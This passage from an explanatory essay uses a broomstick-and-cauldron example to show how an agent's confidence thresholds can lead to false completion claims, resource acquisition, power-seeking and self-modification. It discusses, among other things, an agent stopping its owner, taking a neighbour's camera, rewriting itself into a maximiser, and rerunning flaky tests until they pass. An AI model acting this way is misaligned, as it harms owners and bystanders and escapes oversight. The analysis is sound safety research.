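| Share of goals met before any checking | Unmet goals | Most that the agent could declare met | Share of unmet goals | Share of all declarations |
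|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 500 | 26 | 5.3% | 5% |
| 90% | 100 | 47 | 47% | 5% |

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten could therefore miss nearly half of its failures and still meet its confidence threshold. Its confidence would be justified because failures are rare, but its owner couldn't rely on the agent's own checks to catch them.

These are upper limits, and overshoot often keeps the real figures well below them. With the camera from the first table, the broomstick needs two readings of "full" to pass 0.95, and a cauldron that is not full will produce them only 1% of the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes the usual threshold as "potentially crude" and shows how to lower it for a tester who commits to a last possible look. A broomstick with a 1pm deadline could make that commitment and would then need less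 evidence for the same limit on false declarations, but the limit might no longer hold if it kept looking after 1pm.

Ville's inequality protects only an agent that counts all its evidence. Ramdas and colleagues contrast it with what the statistician Francis Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion", in which researchers collect data until an ordinary significance test gives the answer they want. In an anonymous survey they cite, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. The broomstick would do something similar if it waited for two "full" readings in a row and ignored every "low" reading before them. Even if the cauldron were not full, it would get two in a row after 110 looks on average. A programming agent makes the same mistake when it reruns an unreliable test until it passes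 and then reports the pass.

### What overconfidence does to the error rates

So far the broomstick has known its camera's exact error rate. Now suppose it believes the camera reports "full" for one in ten cauldrons that aren't full, when the true rate is three in ten. It still starts with even odds, which is correct because half of all cauldrons are full. Each "full" reading should multiply those odds by only 3.3, but the broomstick multiplies them by 10.

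| Threshold | Readings taken | Share of declarations the broomstick expects to be false | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.9999 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.999999 | 6 | 0.0001% | 0.07% |

Both guarantees fail at a threshold of 0.95. More than 5% of the declarations are false, and the broomstick declares 9% of the unfilled cauldrons full, above the 5.3% limit that Ville's inequality seemed to set. Higher thresholds still make errors rarer, but the broomstick's own estimate becomes less accurate, off by a factor of 8 at the lowest threshold and more than 700 at the highest. A designer who measured the real error rate could compensate by requiring more evidence. Three readings, which the broomstick would count as a credence of 0.999, are enough to make 95% of its declarations true.

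Overconfidence about the starting odds has a different effect. Suppose the broomstick is right about its camera but assumes that half of all cauldrons are full when only one in ten is. The share of its declarations that are false again rises to 8.3%, but the chance of declaring an unfilled cauldron full stays at 1%, because that chance depends on the camera and not on how many cauldrons are full.

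Pawel notes that the bound on misleading evidence is "obviously invalid" if the model of the data is wrong, and such an error can remove the protection altogether. If the camera that the broomstick believes to be right 90% of the time breaks and reports "full" or "low" at random, the broomstick's odds go up and down by factors of 9 with no overall tendency. If the broomstick has only an upper boundary and nothing else stops it, it will eventually cross that boundary with probability 1, wherever the designer put it. A threshold of 0.999999 would delay the false declaration without preventing it. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* describes a similar case, in which data that fit neither hypothesis make the ratio swing so widely that a patient observer can reach as high or as low a probability as they like. Adding a lower boundary would help somewhat, because the broomstick would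 then give up half the time.

The arithmetic shows that a threshold is no more reliable than the credence it is applied to. We can only learn how overconfident current AI agents are by measuring it, and the evidence on their false claims of completion comes later.

### Many subgoals, each probably met

Most tasks have parts, and an agent may tick off each part as it goes. If a job has twenty independent subgoals and the agent accepts each at a credence of exactly 0.95, the probability that all of them hold is

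0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent has followed its rule for each of the twenty subgoals, but the whole job is probably not done. To have a credence of 0.95 that the whole job is done, the agent needs a credence of about 0.9974 (the twentieth root of 0.95) for each subgoal.

If the subgoals are not independent, the true probability that all of them hold could be higher or lower than 0.36. It is 0.95 if they all succeed or fail together, and it can be as low as zero if no two ever fail together. A designer who does not know how the failures are related can still keep the overall chance of failure to at most 5% by allowing each of the twenty subgoals a one-in-400 chance of failure. This works because the probability of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which here is 5%.

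With good evidence, the stricter standard requires few extra readings. Odds of about 390 to 1 take three readings from the camera in the first table, compared with two for 0.95, so twenty cauldrons would need 60 readings instead of 40. Even with a thousand cauldrons, five readings each would be enough. A designer goes wrong by setting a threshold for single subgoals and assuming that it applies to the whole job. Checking the finished job directly, where possible, avoids this problem because the agent can then apply its threshold to the claim that Mickey cares about.

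A closely related difficulty is the lottery paradox, which philosophers trace to Henry Kyburg's work of 1961. It arises for the threshold view of belief, on which a person believes something outright if and only if their credence in it reaches a certain level. *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations* (Huang 2022) gives the standard version. In a large enough lottery with one winning ticket, a person's credence that any given ticket will lose is above the threshold, so they believe of each ticket that it will lose, even though they also believe that one ticket will win.

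At a threshold of 0.95, the paradox arises with only 21 tickets. Suppose an agent runs 21 jobs and learns from a log that exactly one failed, but not which one. Its credence that any particular job succeeded is 20/21, or 0.952, so it can mark all 21 as done even though it knows one failed. The independent subgoals are a milder case, because there the agent has good reason to expect a failure but no proof of one.

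An agent that kept every credence and multiplied them would not go wrong in either case. Huang explains why people might still want outright beliefs. Tracking every credence takes a lot of memory and calculation, while a settled belief lets a person close an inquiry and use the answer as a premise in deciding what to do next. An agent that marks a subgoal "done" gets the same benefits but loses the remaining 5% of doubt.

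Some philosophers respond by letting the threshold depend on the stakes. Huang normally believes that the first metro in Toronto leaves at 6am, but if she had a flight at 8am she would check the timetable, even with no new reason to think it had changed. Philosophers disagree about whether this is because her threshold for belief has risen or her credence has fallen. For an AI agent, raising the threshold seems the better design, because if its credence fell whenever the stakes rose, it would no longer match how often the agent was right.

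Huang used computer simulations to compare four types of threshold rule in decisions under time pressure. Their relative performance depended on the task's difficulty and the stakes, and no simple rule did well across the whole range. She argues that a rule flexible enough to do so is too complicated to save much thought. Her simulated agents were meant to resemble people with limited memories, so the result may not apply to software that can store thousands of credences.

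### What happens as the required confidence rises to certainty?

So far the broomstick has judged a single cauldron, but an agent may also have to find out which of several options is good enough. Researchers study this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know, and it learns about an option only by trying it.

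Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, split Simon's idea of satisficing into two conditions that correspond to the cauldron's two thresholds. *Satisfaction*, the outcome threshold, means that an option's average reward is at least some level M. *Sufficiency*, the confidence threshold, means that the agent's credence that the option is satisfactory exceeds 1 − δ. A δ of 0.05 requires more than 95% confidence, and a δ of zero requires certainty.

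They measure performance by regret, the reward an agent loses by choosing worse options than it could have. In their version, an agent incurs regret only when it picks an option that falls short of M without being sufficiently confident in it. The four combinations of the two thresholds give these results over T rounds:

| | Certainty required (δ = 0) | Confidence of 1 − δ is enough |
|---|---|---|
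| Only the best option will do | Regret grows at least as fast as log T | Regret can stay below a fixed limit |
| Any option that reaches M will do | Regret grows at least as fast as log T | Regret can stay below a fixed limit |

The lower left cell applies to Bostrom's paperclip example. An agent that accepts any good-enough option but must be certain it has found one never stops exploring. Lowering M makes the goal easier, but the agent still explores forever. It settles on acceptable options after a finite time only if the designer relaxes the confidence threshold.

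For an agent with δ above zero, the evidence needed grows roughly as

log(1/δ) / ε²

where ε is the amount by which an unsatisfactory option falls short. The logarithm is the price of nines again, as with the camera. The square means that near misses are much more expensive. One of the algorithms that Reverdy and colleagues propose has an explicit limit on how often an unsatisfactory option can cause regret. If the option falls short by one standard deviation of the reward, the limit works out at about 19 times for 95% confidence, 65 for 99.99% and 100 for 99.9999%. Halving the shortfall at 95% confidence raises it from 19 to about 73, so distinguishing a nearly satisfactory option from a satisfactory one can cost more than several extra nines.

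The evidence required grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, which has no upper limit as δ approaches zero, so the requirement keeps growing as the threshold nears certainty. Each algorithm calculates an optimistic estimate of every option's average reward at a chosen confidence level. The version for agents that accept 1 − δ keeps that level fixed. The version for agents that require certainty raises it slightly every round, so its estimate for a neglected option eventually rises enough that it tries the option again, and exploration never ends.

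The fixed limit on regret is partly a matter of definition, however, because Reverdy and colleagues count no regret for choosing an option once the agent is confident enough in it, even if the option is unsatisfactory. Under an ordinary definition, this premature success would add the full shortfall to regret in every later round. If a calibrated agent settles at 95% confidence, and a bad option would lose 1 unit per round, the average loss could be as much as 0.05 units per round for as long as the agent keeps choosing. Over enough rounds, this adds up to more than the slowly growing loss of an efficient agent that never stops exploring. A threshold of 0.95 might therefore suit a cauldron that needs filling once, but be too low for a choice the agent will repeat a million times.

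## Why can a high threshold lead an agent to acquire resources?

With a camera that never breaks, each extra nine on the threshold costs the broomstick only one more reading. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the camera is stuck and reports "full" whatever the water level. When it isn't stuck, it behaves as before, always reporting "full" for a full cauldron and doing so one time in ten for a cauldron that is not full. A full cauldron is then certain to produce a run of n "full" readings. A cauldron that is not full can produce the same run in two ways: the camera may be stuck, or a working camera may make the same mistake n times. The odds after n readings are therefore

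odds = starting odds ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1ⁿ)

More readings shrink the second term in the brackets towards zero but don't affect the first. If the broomstick starts with even odds, its odds can never exceed 1,000 to 1, a credence of about 0.999001.

| "Full" readings | Credence if the camera cannot stick | Credence with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.908 |
| 2 | 0.9901 | 0.9891 |
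| 3 | 0.9990 | 0.9980 |
| 4 | 0.99990 | 0.99890 |
| 6 | 0.9999990 | 0.9990000 |
| 1,000 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.9990010 |

The agent can just reach a threshold of 0.999, although it now takes six readings instead of three. It cannot reach 0.9999, which requires odds of 9,999 to 1, about ten times the limit. Even if nine cauldrons in ten were full to begin with, the limit would rise only to 9,000 to 1.

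The stuck camera is an example of a shared fault, a single defect that corrupts many checks at once, so repeating them adds little. A second camera avoids this problem if the two fail independently. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck, the chance that both are stuck is one in a million, and the ceiling on the broomstick's credence rises to about 0.999999. Three "full" readings from one camera and two from the other are then enough to pass 0.9999, while a million readings from the first camera alone would not be. But if both cameras run the same software, and there is a 1 in 5,000 chance of a bug that makes every camera report "full", the ceiling falls to about 0.9998 however many cameras the broomstick adds.

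Beyond a certain point, then, a higher threshold requires a different kind of evidence. The broomstick might need a dipstick, a set of scales, or computing time to test the camera's software. (Doubts about its own reasoning impose a ceiling too, and no extra instrument can remove that one.)

Evidence about the present also cannot settle what will happen before the deadline. Suppose that at 12:40 the broomstick is certain that the cauldron is full, but there is a 1 in 500 chance that somebody will knock it over before 1pm. Its credence that the cauldron will be full at 1pm is 0.998, and better cameras cannot raise it. To reach a threshold of 0.9999, the broomstick would have to prevent at least 19 in 20 of those accidents, perhaps by locking the door or standing guard. If the most likely cause of failure is Mickey changing his mind and emptying the cauldron, the broomstick can reach its threshold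 only by stopping Mickey.

The broomstick may need only two cheap cameras and a lock to meet a threshold that looks extreme. The resources it needs depend on which doubts remain and how much it takes to remove them.

### When the threshold is out of reach

An agent's design determines what it does when it cannot reach its threshold. A stopping rule never takes effect if its threshold is unreachable. For example, a maximising broomstick with one camera cannot reach a threshold of 0.9999, so it behaves as if it had no stopping rule. It keeps looking for ways to raise the chance of a full cauldron, such as getting a second camera. A designer who raised the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9999 out of caution would have accidentally disabled the stopping rule.

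A bandit algorithm can keep exploring when its target is too high to reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) compares algorithms that look for an option whose average reward reaches a target. The target is an outcome threshold, but an agent that can never meet it is in the same position as one whose confidence threshold is too high. One of these algorithms, Michel and Ortner's SAT-UCB, chooses among the options that have reached the target so far. If there are none, it explores using UCB, a standard method for finding the best option. With an unattainable target, SAT-UCB therefore acts as an ordinary optimiser, except when lucky results make an option appear to meet the target for a while.

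The rule that Shinriki and colleagues study, Risk-sensitive Satisficing, does worse than that. It gives each option a score:

score = share of past trials spent on the option × (its average reward − target)

The agent picks the option with the highest score. When every option falls short of the target, all the scores are negative, and options the agent has rarely tried score closer to zero, so it keeps returning to them. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%. With a target of 50%, the agent settles on the first machine. With a target of 90%, the shortfalls are 30 and 50 percentage points, and the scores balance only when the agent gives the better machine five-eighths of its trials and the worse one three-eighths. It would keep doing this indefinitely, winning 52.5% of the time when it could win 60%. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues found that adjusting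 the target based on the evidence reduced this kind of loss.

A plan-acceptance rule can fail more safely. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a satisficer as an agent that chooses at random among the options that reach its threshold. Under the formal definition, given in an appendix, the agent chooses nothing if no option reaches the threshold. A broomstick built this way would stand still, and its designer could have it tell Mickey why. Mickey would have no water, but the broomstick wouldn't take the neighbours' cameras. The danger returns if the designer wants the broomstick always to do something, and so has it fall back on the plan most likely to succeed when none reaches the threshold.

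An agent that is short of its target may also have reason to gamble. Shinriki and colleagues cite foraging studies in which animals tended to prefer variable food sources when they expected to get less than they needed, and reliable ones when they expected to get enough. Suppose a bird needs 10 grams of food to survive the night. One patch always yields 8 grams, and another yields 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both average 8 grams, but only the variable patch gives the bird a chance of surviving. If the bird needed only 7 grams, the reliable patch would be the only safe choice.

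A *confidence* threshold can encourage gambling if the designer puts it in the agent's goal rather than in a stopping rule. Suppose the broomstick has a credence of 0.90, a threshold of 0.95 and time for one more action. Adding another bucket would certainly raise its credence to 0.93. Opening a sluice would raise it to 0.96 with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.4 would make a mess that lowered it to 0.50. The overall chance of success is 0.776 with the sluice and 0.93 with the bucket, so a maximiser with a stopping rule would choose the bucket. A broomstick with a credence goal would open the sluice, because the bucket cannot raise its credence to 0.95.

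### What the threshold lets through

A plan-acceptance rule allows every plan that reaches the threshold, however extreme. Raising the threshold can make extreme plans a larger share of those that remain. For example, a higher threshold might rule out a larger share of the plans that involve carrying buckets than of those that involve flooding the valley.

| Threshold | Ordinary plans that pass | Extreme plans that pass | Extreme share |
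|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 18 | 2 | 10% |

The higher threshold has excluded nearly all the ordinary plans without adding any extreme ones. Carrying buckets is quite reliable, but seldom 99.99% reliable. If the broomstick picked an acceptable plan at random, raising the threshold would make it 100 times more likely to flood the valley.

The example assumes that extreme plans are more reliable than ordinary ones, which is plausible for a very capable agent that nobody can stop. For a weaker agent, extreme plans may be less reliable, because the villagers would notice someone flooding the valley and intervene. A stricter threshold would then rule out the extreme plans first. The percentages also depend on how plans are counted. If each extreme plan came in 100 variants, differing only in where the broomstick breached the dam, extreme plans would make up 9% of the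 total at the lower threshold and 92% at the higher one. A real agent would probably not choose a plan at random, so its behaviour would depend on the order in which it searched.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers two ways of making the paperclip AI a satisficer. The first is to widen the target, so that any number of paperclips between 999,000 and 1,001,000 will do. He argues that this fails for the same reason as a target of exactly a million. The second is to have the AI stop searching once it finds a plan with more than a 95% probability of success. But he argues that nothing guarantees it will find a sensible plan first, such as building a single factory. The first plan it finds might be the one that maximises the probability of success, which would also exceed the 95% threshold. He does not estimate how likely this is. It seems unlikely for a program that builds plans up from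 simple steps, but for one that already contains a powerful optimiser, "run the optimiser" may well be the shortest plan available.

### Do satisficers tend to seek power?

In work published in 2021, Turner and other colleagues had proved that in certain simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that do not maximise, including satisficers. They illustrate it with the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and compare a maximiser with a satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3:

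| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Dies | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | Dies | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | Survives | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | Survives | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | Survives | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | Survives | 100% |

The maximiser survives under four of the six utility functions. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive, and it is certain to survive under two of the six. Each agent survives two-thirds of the time on average across all six. The averages match because neither agent has a built-in preference for any outcome. Each therefore reaches all three outcomes equally often across all possible orderings of the utilities, and two of those outcomes require survival. An agent that picks an outcome at random, or one that always seeks the *lowest* utility, has the same average survival rate.

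Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if rearranging its goal in this way can change its choice. Their main theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose that each goal that makes the agent favour A can be rearranged into n goals that make it favour B, and that no two goals favouring A share any of these rearranged goals. Then among all the rearrangements of any goal, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. If the agent can reach the outcomes in B only by staying active or gaining control of something, most rearrangements will favour doing so.

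For satisficers, the proof in the appendix requires a finite set of options in which B contains n *copies* of A, meaning that swapping the labels on outcomes can turn A into n parts of B while leaving the full set of options unchanged. It isn't enough for B to be larger. Suppose that going right gave Pac-Man a choice of two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other with the chances reversed. He would still have two options on the right and one on the left, but neither gamble is a copy of certain death. A maximiser would then choose the ghost in four of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes. Real-world plans are nearly always gambles, so it is unclear whether the theorem applies to them.

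The theorem also doesn't show that a *higher* threshold makes an agent seek more power, because it holds for satisficers at any threshold. If Pac-Man's threshold rises from 3 to 6, the satisficer accepts only the best outcome and behaves like the maximiser, but its average chance of survival is still two in three. The result is better evidence that a low threshold would not remove the tendency to seek power.

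Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. For example, the theorem does not cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its goal. They also distinguish choosing a random outcome, which they compare to driving to a randomly chosen destination, from choosing random actions, which they compare to turning the steering wheel at random. A satisficer that picks an acceptable plan and carries it out competently is like the driver with a destination. An agent that can't plan that well may never reach the outcomes that require power.

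### Random goals and real agents

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes how much such theorems show about any particular agent. He concentrates on the 2021 version but expects many of his points to apply to its successors. His most important objection is that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert", meaning that an agent acts on the goal it has, even if most rearrangements of that goal would favour something else. He imagines someone who puts a value of 1 on helping an old woman across the street and −100 on robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit one.

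The objection is decisive if Mickey can specify the broomstick's goal exactly. Suppose there are ten end states, and his goal gives a score of 1 only to the state where the broomstick rests beside a full cauldron. Swapping that score with the score of any of the other nine states would produce a goal that keeps the broomstick running. The broomstick has none of those nine goals, so it fills the cauldron and rests.

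The objection is weaker if the designers don't know what goal their agent will end up with. Turner and Tadepalli suggest, in a passage they label as speculation, that different reward settings in training would produce different internal goals. If so, the possible goals matter because any of them might turn out to be the real one. But counting rearrangements gives the right probabilities only if training is about equally likely to produce each goal. Thorstad doubts this for agents that are good at learning values from reasonable training. Neither side has measured how likely training is to produce each goal.

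Thorstad's second objection concerns how the theorem counts options. In the 2021 model, shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere, so it offers few options. He replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that the agent will prefer to go there under most rearranged goals, so designers could make the agent safe by giving it a Dreamland. A defender might answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but he points out that it abandons the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. The invented tally of broomstick plans has the same weakness, since its percentages changed when one plan became 100 variants.

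In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considers an agent with random desires. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to favour keeping options open, but argues that this need not mean disempowering people, since a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options. A bias towards having options also differs from a bias towards guaranteeing them. An agent might prefer a gamble that leads to ten further choices if it succeeds and none if it fails over a safe course that leads to one.

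The first of Gallow's biases, toward leaving less to chance, matters most for confidence thresholds. Gallow describes it as a tendency among agents whose desires are unknown, but a threshold of 0.9999 makes it a requirement. A broomstick with that threshold has to leave almost nothing about the cauldron to chance. The rest of the world can be unpredictable, as long as none of it affects the cauldron before 1pm.

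Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power, concluding that power is useful for most goals in several precise senses. He expects this conclusion to help more in predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of attaining absolute or nearly absolute power, a chance that few agents assigned to fill a cauldron would have.

### When every acceptable plan needs more resources

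*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an older model that doesn't use random goals. An agent with a fixed utility function acts in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, it chooses an action in every region and divides its resources among them. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Some eventually replace the resources they use, as solar panels generate the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan of such actions a "cheap lunch".

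Suppose the condition of some region doesn't affect the agent's score. Let u be the highest score the agent can achieve elsewhere without using anything from that region. The theorem is that if a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a score above u, every optimal strategy takes resources from it. This is because any strategy that leaves the region alone scores at most u. By a further theorem, even an agent that cares somewhat about the region takes the resources if they would raise its score elsewhere by more than anything that happened in the region could lower it.

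The model also includes a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about, and it can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to flip a bit. It burns every bit, except perhaps one, in the region it doesn't care about if the other regions start with enough 0s. Anyone living in a region it does care about would fare little better, because the agent burns or rewrites nearly everything there.

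This agent is a maximiser, so any improvement on u is enough. For a broomstick with a plan-acceptance rule, it matters whether the threshold p is higher than u. If p is no higher, at least one acceptable plan leaves the region alone. If p is higher and some plan can still reach it, every acceptable plan must take resources from outside. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the same reasoning, with the probability of success as the score.

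In the stuck camera example, suppose that half of the broomstick's first attempts to fill the cauldron fall short, and that a second attempt always succeeds. Its best plan with one camera is to pour, take plenty of readings and refill if any of them is "low". This fails only if the first attempt falls short and the camera is also stuck. The probability of both is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, so u is 0.9995. If the only other instrument is a neighbour's camera, using both cameras would raise the probability of success to 0.9999995. At a threshold of 0.95 or 0.999, the broomstick has an acceptable plan that leaves the neighbour's camera alone, but at 0.9999 every acceptable plan uses it.

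Whether a threshold is dangerously high therefore depends on what the agent already has. If Mickey gave the broomstick two independent cameras at the start, it could meet a threshold of 0.9999 without touching the neighbour's property. It might still choose a plan that used the neighbour's camera, since a plan-acceptance rule allows waste, but it would no longer need that camera to meet the threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubted that satisficing would make a powerful agent safe, since the agent could still meet the threshold by building a maximiser.

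The broomstick might steal, buy or borrow the camera. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades and cooperates only as long as this gains it more than taking resources by force. A broomstick that is indifferent to the neighbour would buy the camera if stealing it were too likely to fail. If its utility function gave enough weight to the neighbour's property, a plan that involved theft would score too low to pass the threshold, but a plan to borrow the camera might pass.

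Thorstad's account of what it takes to show that AI is dangerous also applies here. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. He thinks advanced systems may be similar. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about an agent with tools and a threshold to reach, since a model's answers in conversation may not match its behaviour during a long task.

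Tarsney argues that the older model lacks generality because its separate regions and rules for producing resources are substantial assumptions about the agent's situation. The comparison between p and u needs few of those assumptions but predicts much less. Once the broomstick has two working cameras, its best plan without further resources succeeds with probability 0.9999995. That is above its threshold of 0.9999, so the rule gives it no reason to acquire a third. A maximiser whose stopping threshold is higher than any probability it can reach would take the third camera if that raised the chance of a full cauldron at all, and then look for a fourth.

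## Why can a threshold lead an agent to change itself or its beliefs?

The cameras, locks and dams in the earlier examples were all outside the broomstick, but the program that controls it is also part of the world. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle modify itself, for example by changing its source code. A broomstick that can reach a bucket may also be able to reach a keyboard, and if rewriting its program would help it meet its threshold, it has the same reason to consider this as any other plan. Which changes would help depends mostly on where the designer put the threshold.

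### Becoming a maximiser

The best-known argument of this kind concerns agents with a plan-acceptance rule. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made it in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short post on the forum LessWrong. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong argues that an agent able to rewrite itself has a very easy way to reach such a level, because

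E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. Suppose a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its target. If rewriting itself is simple, it may be easier for the satisficer to become a maximiser and carry out the strategy that way. Armstrong concludes that, unless designers can reliably rule out this change, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

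In the cauldron's case, if any plan has at least a 95% chance of success, a maximiser with the same knowledge would choose that plan or one at least as good. "Become a maximiser" is therefore acceptable whenever any plan is, as long as the rewriting goes smoothly. This shows that the satisficer would accept the change, but not that it would *want* it, which is what Armstrong's title claims. One commenter asked why an agent whose expected utility was already high enough wouldn't be satisfied to remain a satisficer. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. That is true, but if carrying twelve buckets also meets the target, the broomstick has no reason to prefer rewriting itself.

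Another commenter, BruceyB, supplied a case in which the satisficer does have a reason. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected winnings are:

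Stay a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
Become a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

She can reach 9 only by becoming a maximiser, so she rewrites herself as one. The same thing can happen with a confidence threshold of 0.95. Suppose half the time the broomstick's only plan will have a 92% chance of success. The rest of the time, it will first find a plan with a 95% chance, and would find one with a 98% chance if it kept looking. A satisficer would succeed 93.5% of the time and a maximiser 95%, so only a maximiser would meet the threshold.

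BruceyB called the case contrived, and Sally does not need to become a maximiser. She could raise her target to 10 during the show, or resolve to turn down the first prize. Still, the case shows that an agent can meet its threshold in each choice where that is possible and miss it over the whole series.

Another objection is that an agent choosing a whole strategy in advance would pick "refuse the first prize and take the second" without rewriting anything. Armstrong thought this supported his view, because such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. He added that a satisficer with limited computing power might still rewrite itself as a precaution, in case it couldn't work out every strategy beforehand. But someone else in the thread noted that this agent is closer to the original satisficer than to a maximiser. When several strategies reach the target, it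 still chooses between them in its old way. With a target of 8.5, for example, Sally could accept either prize.

Other commenters thought that Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. His agent has in effect the score min(E[paperclips], 9), so it would be fully satisfied by a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which is 10 on average. An agent with the score E[min(paperclips, 9)] would reject that gamble and just make nine. Armstrong replied that the second agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and one of the objectors eventually agreed that satisficers either are maximisers or soon become them. The difference between the two formulas matters for the cauldron as well:

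min(E[U], 0.95) gives every plan with at least a 95% chance of success the same score.
E[min(U, 0.95)] = 0.95 × P(full), so a 99.99% plan still scores higher than a 99.9% plan.

Only the first contains a confidence threshold. The second describes the original maximising broomstick with slightly lower scores.

Alignment researchers describe the weakness of satisficers as a lack of stability. LessWrong defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. Arbital's *Other-izing* classes satisficing as "reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable" because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximiser. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* observes that at many steps in an agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranking solution would be just as easy as taking a random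 high-ranking one. In a program that already scores its plans, switching to the highest-ranking one could mean changing a single line.

Armstrong's later post *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) traces the problem to the lack of an upper limit. A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches the threshold, so a plan with higher expected utility is always at least as acceptable. Armstrong then considers agents that also reject plans whose expected utility is too high. In his example, an agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6, and there are three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. One action will be removed at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. It gets an average of exactly 5 if it chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These preferences are circular, so no maximiser could have them. Every consistent ranking of the three actions gives an average outside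 the agent's range.

A broomstick that accepted only plans with between a 95% and a 97% chance of success would have to reject diverting the stream, which is 99.99% reliable. But it could divert the stream with probability 0.96 and otherwise do nothing. That plan has about a 96% chance of success, so the broomstick would accept it, and Mickey's workshop would still flood 96 times in 100. Armstrong acknowledges that an agent with this design can make an extreme plan acceptable by adding deliberate inefficiency.

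Armstrong's argument therefore works best as a warning that a rule for accepting plans doesn't exclude self-modification. How often a satisficer would choose to modify itself depends on the order in which it considers plans and how reliable it expects the rewriting to be. If there were a 10% chance that the new program would crash and leave the cauldron empty, the plan "become a maximiser" would fail the 95% threshold.

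### Improving its own reasoning

A high threshold can also give an agent a more respectable reason to change itself. A fault shared by all its cameras limits the broomstick's credence, and so does a fault in the memory or logic that it uses to interpret them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the arithmetic for a different problem, expert estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the expert's argument is sound, then

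P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion provides only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument also lowers a very high probability, just as it raises a very low one.

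For the broomstick, X is a full cauldron. Suppose its reasoning gives a probability of 0.999999, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this reasoning is flawed, in which case the cauldron is as likely to be full as not. Its credence should be

0.999999 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.9995

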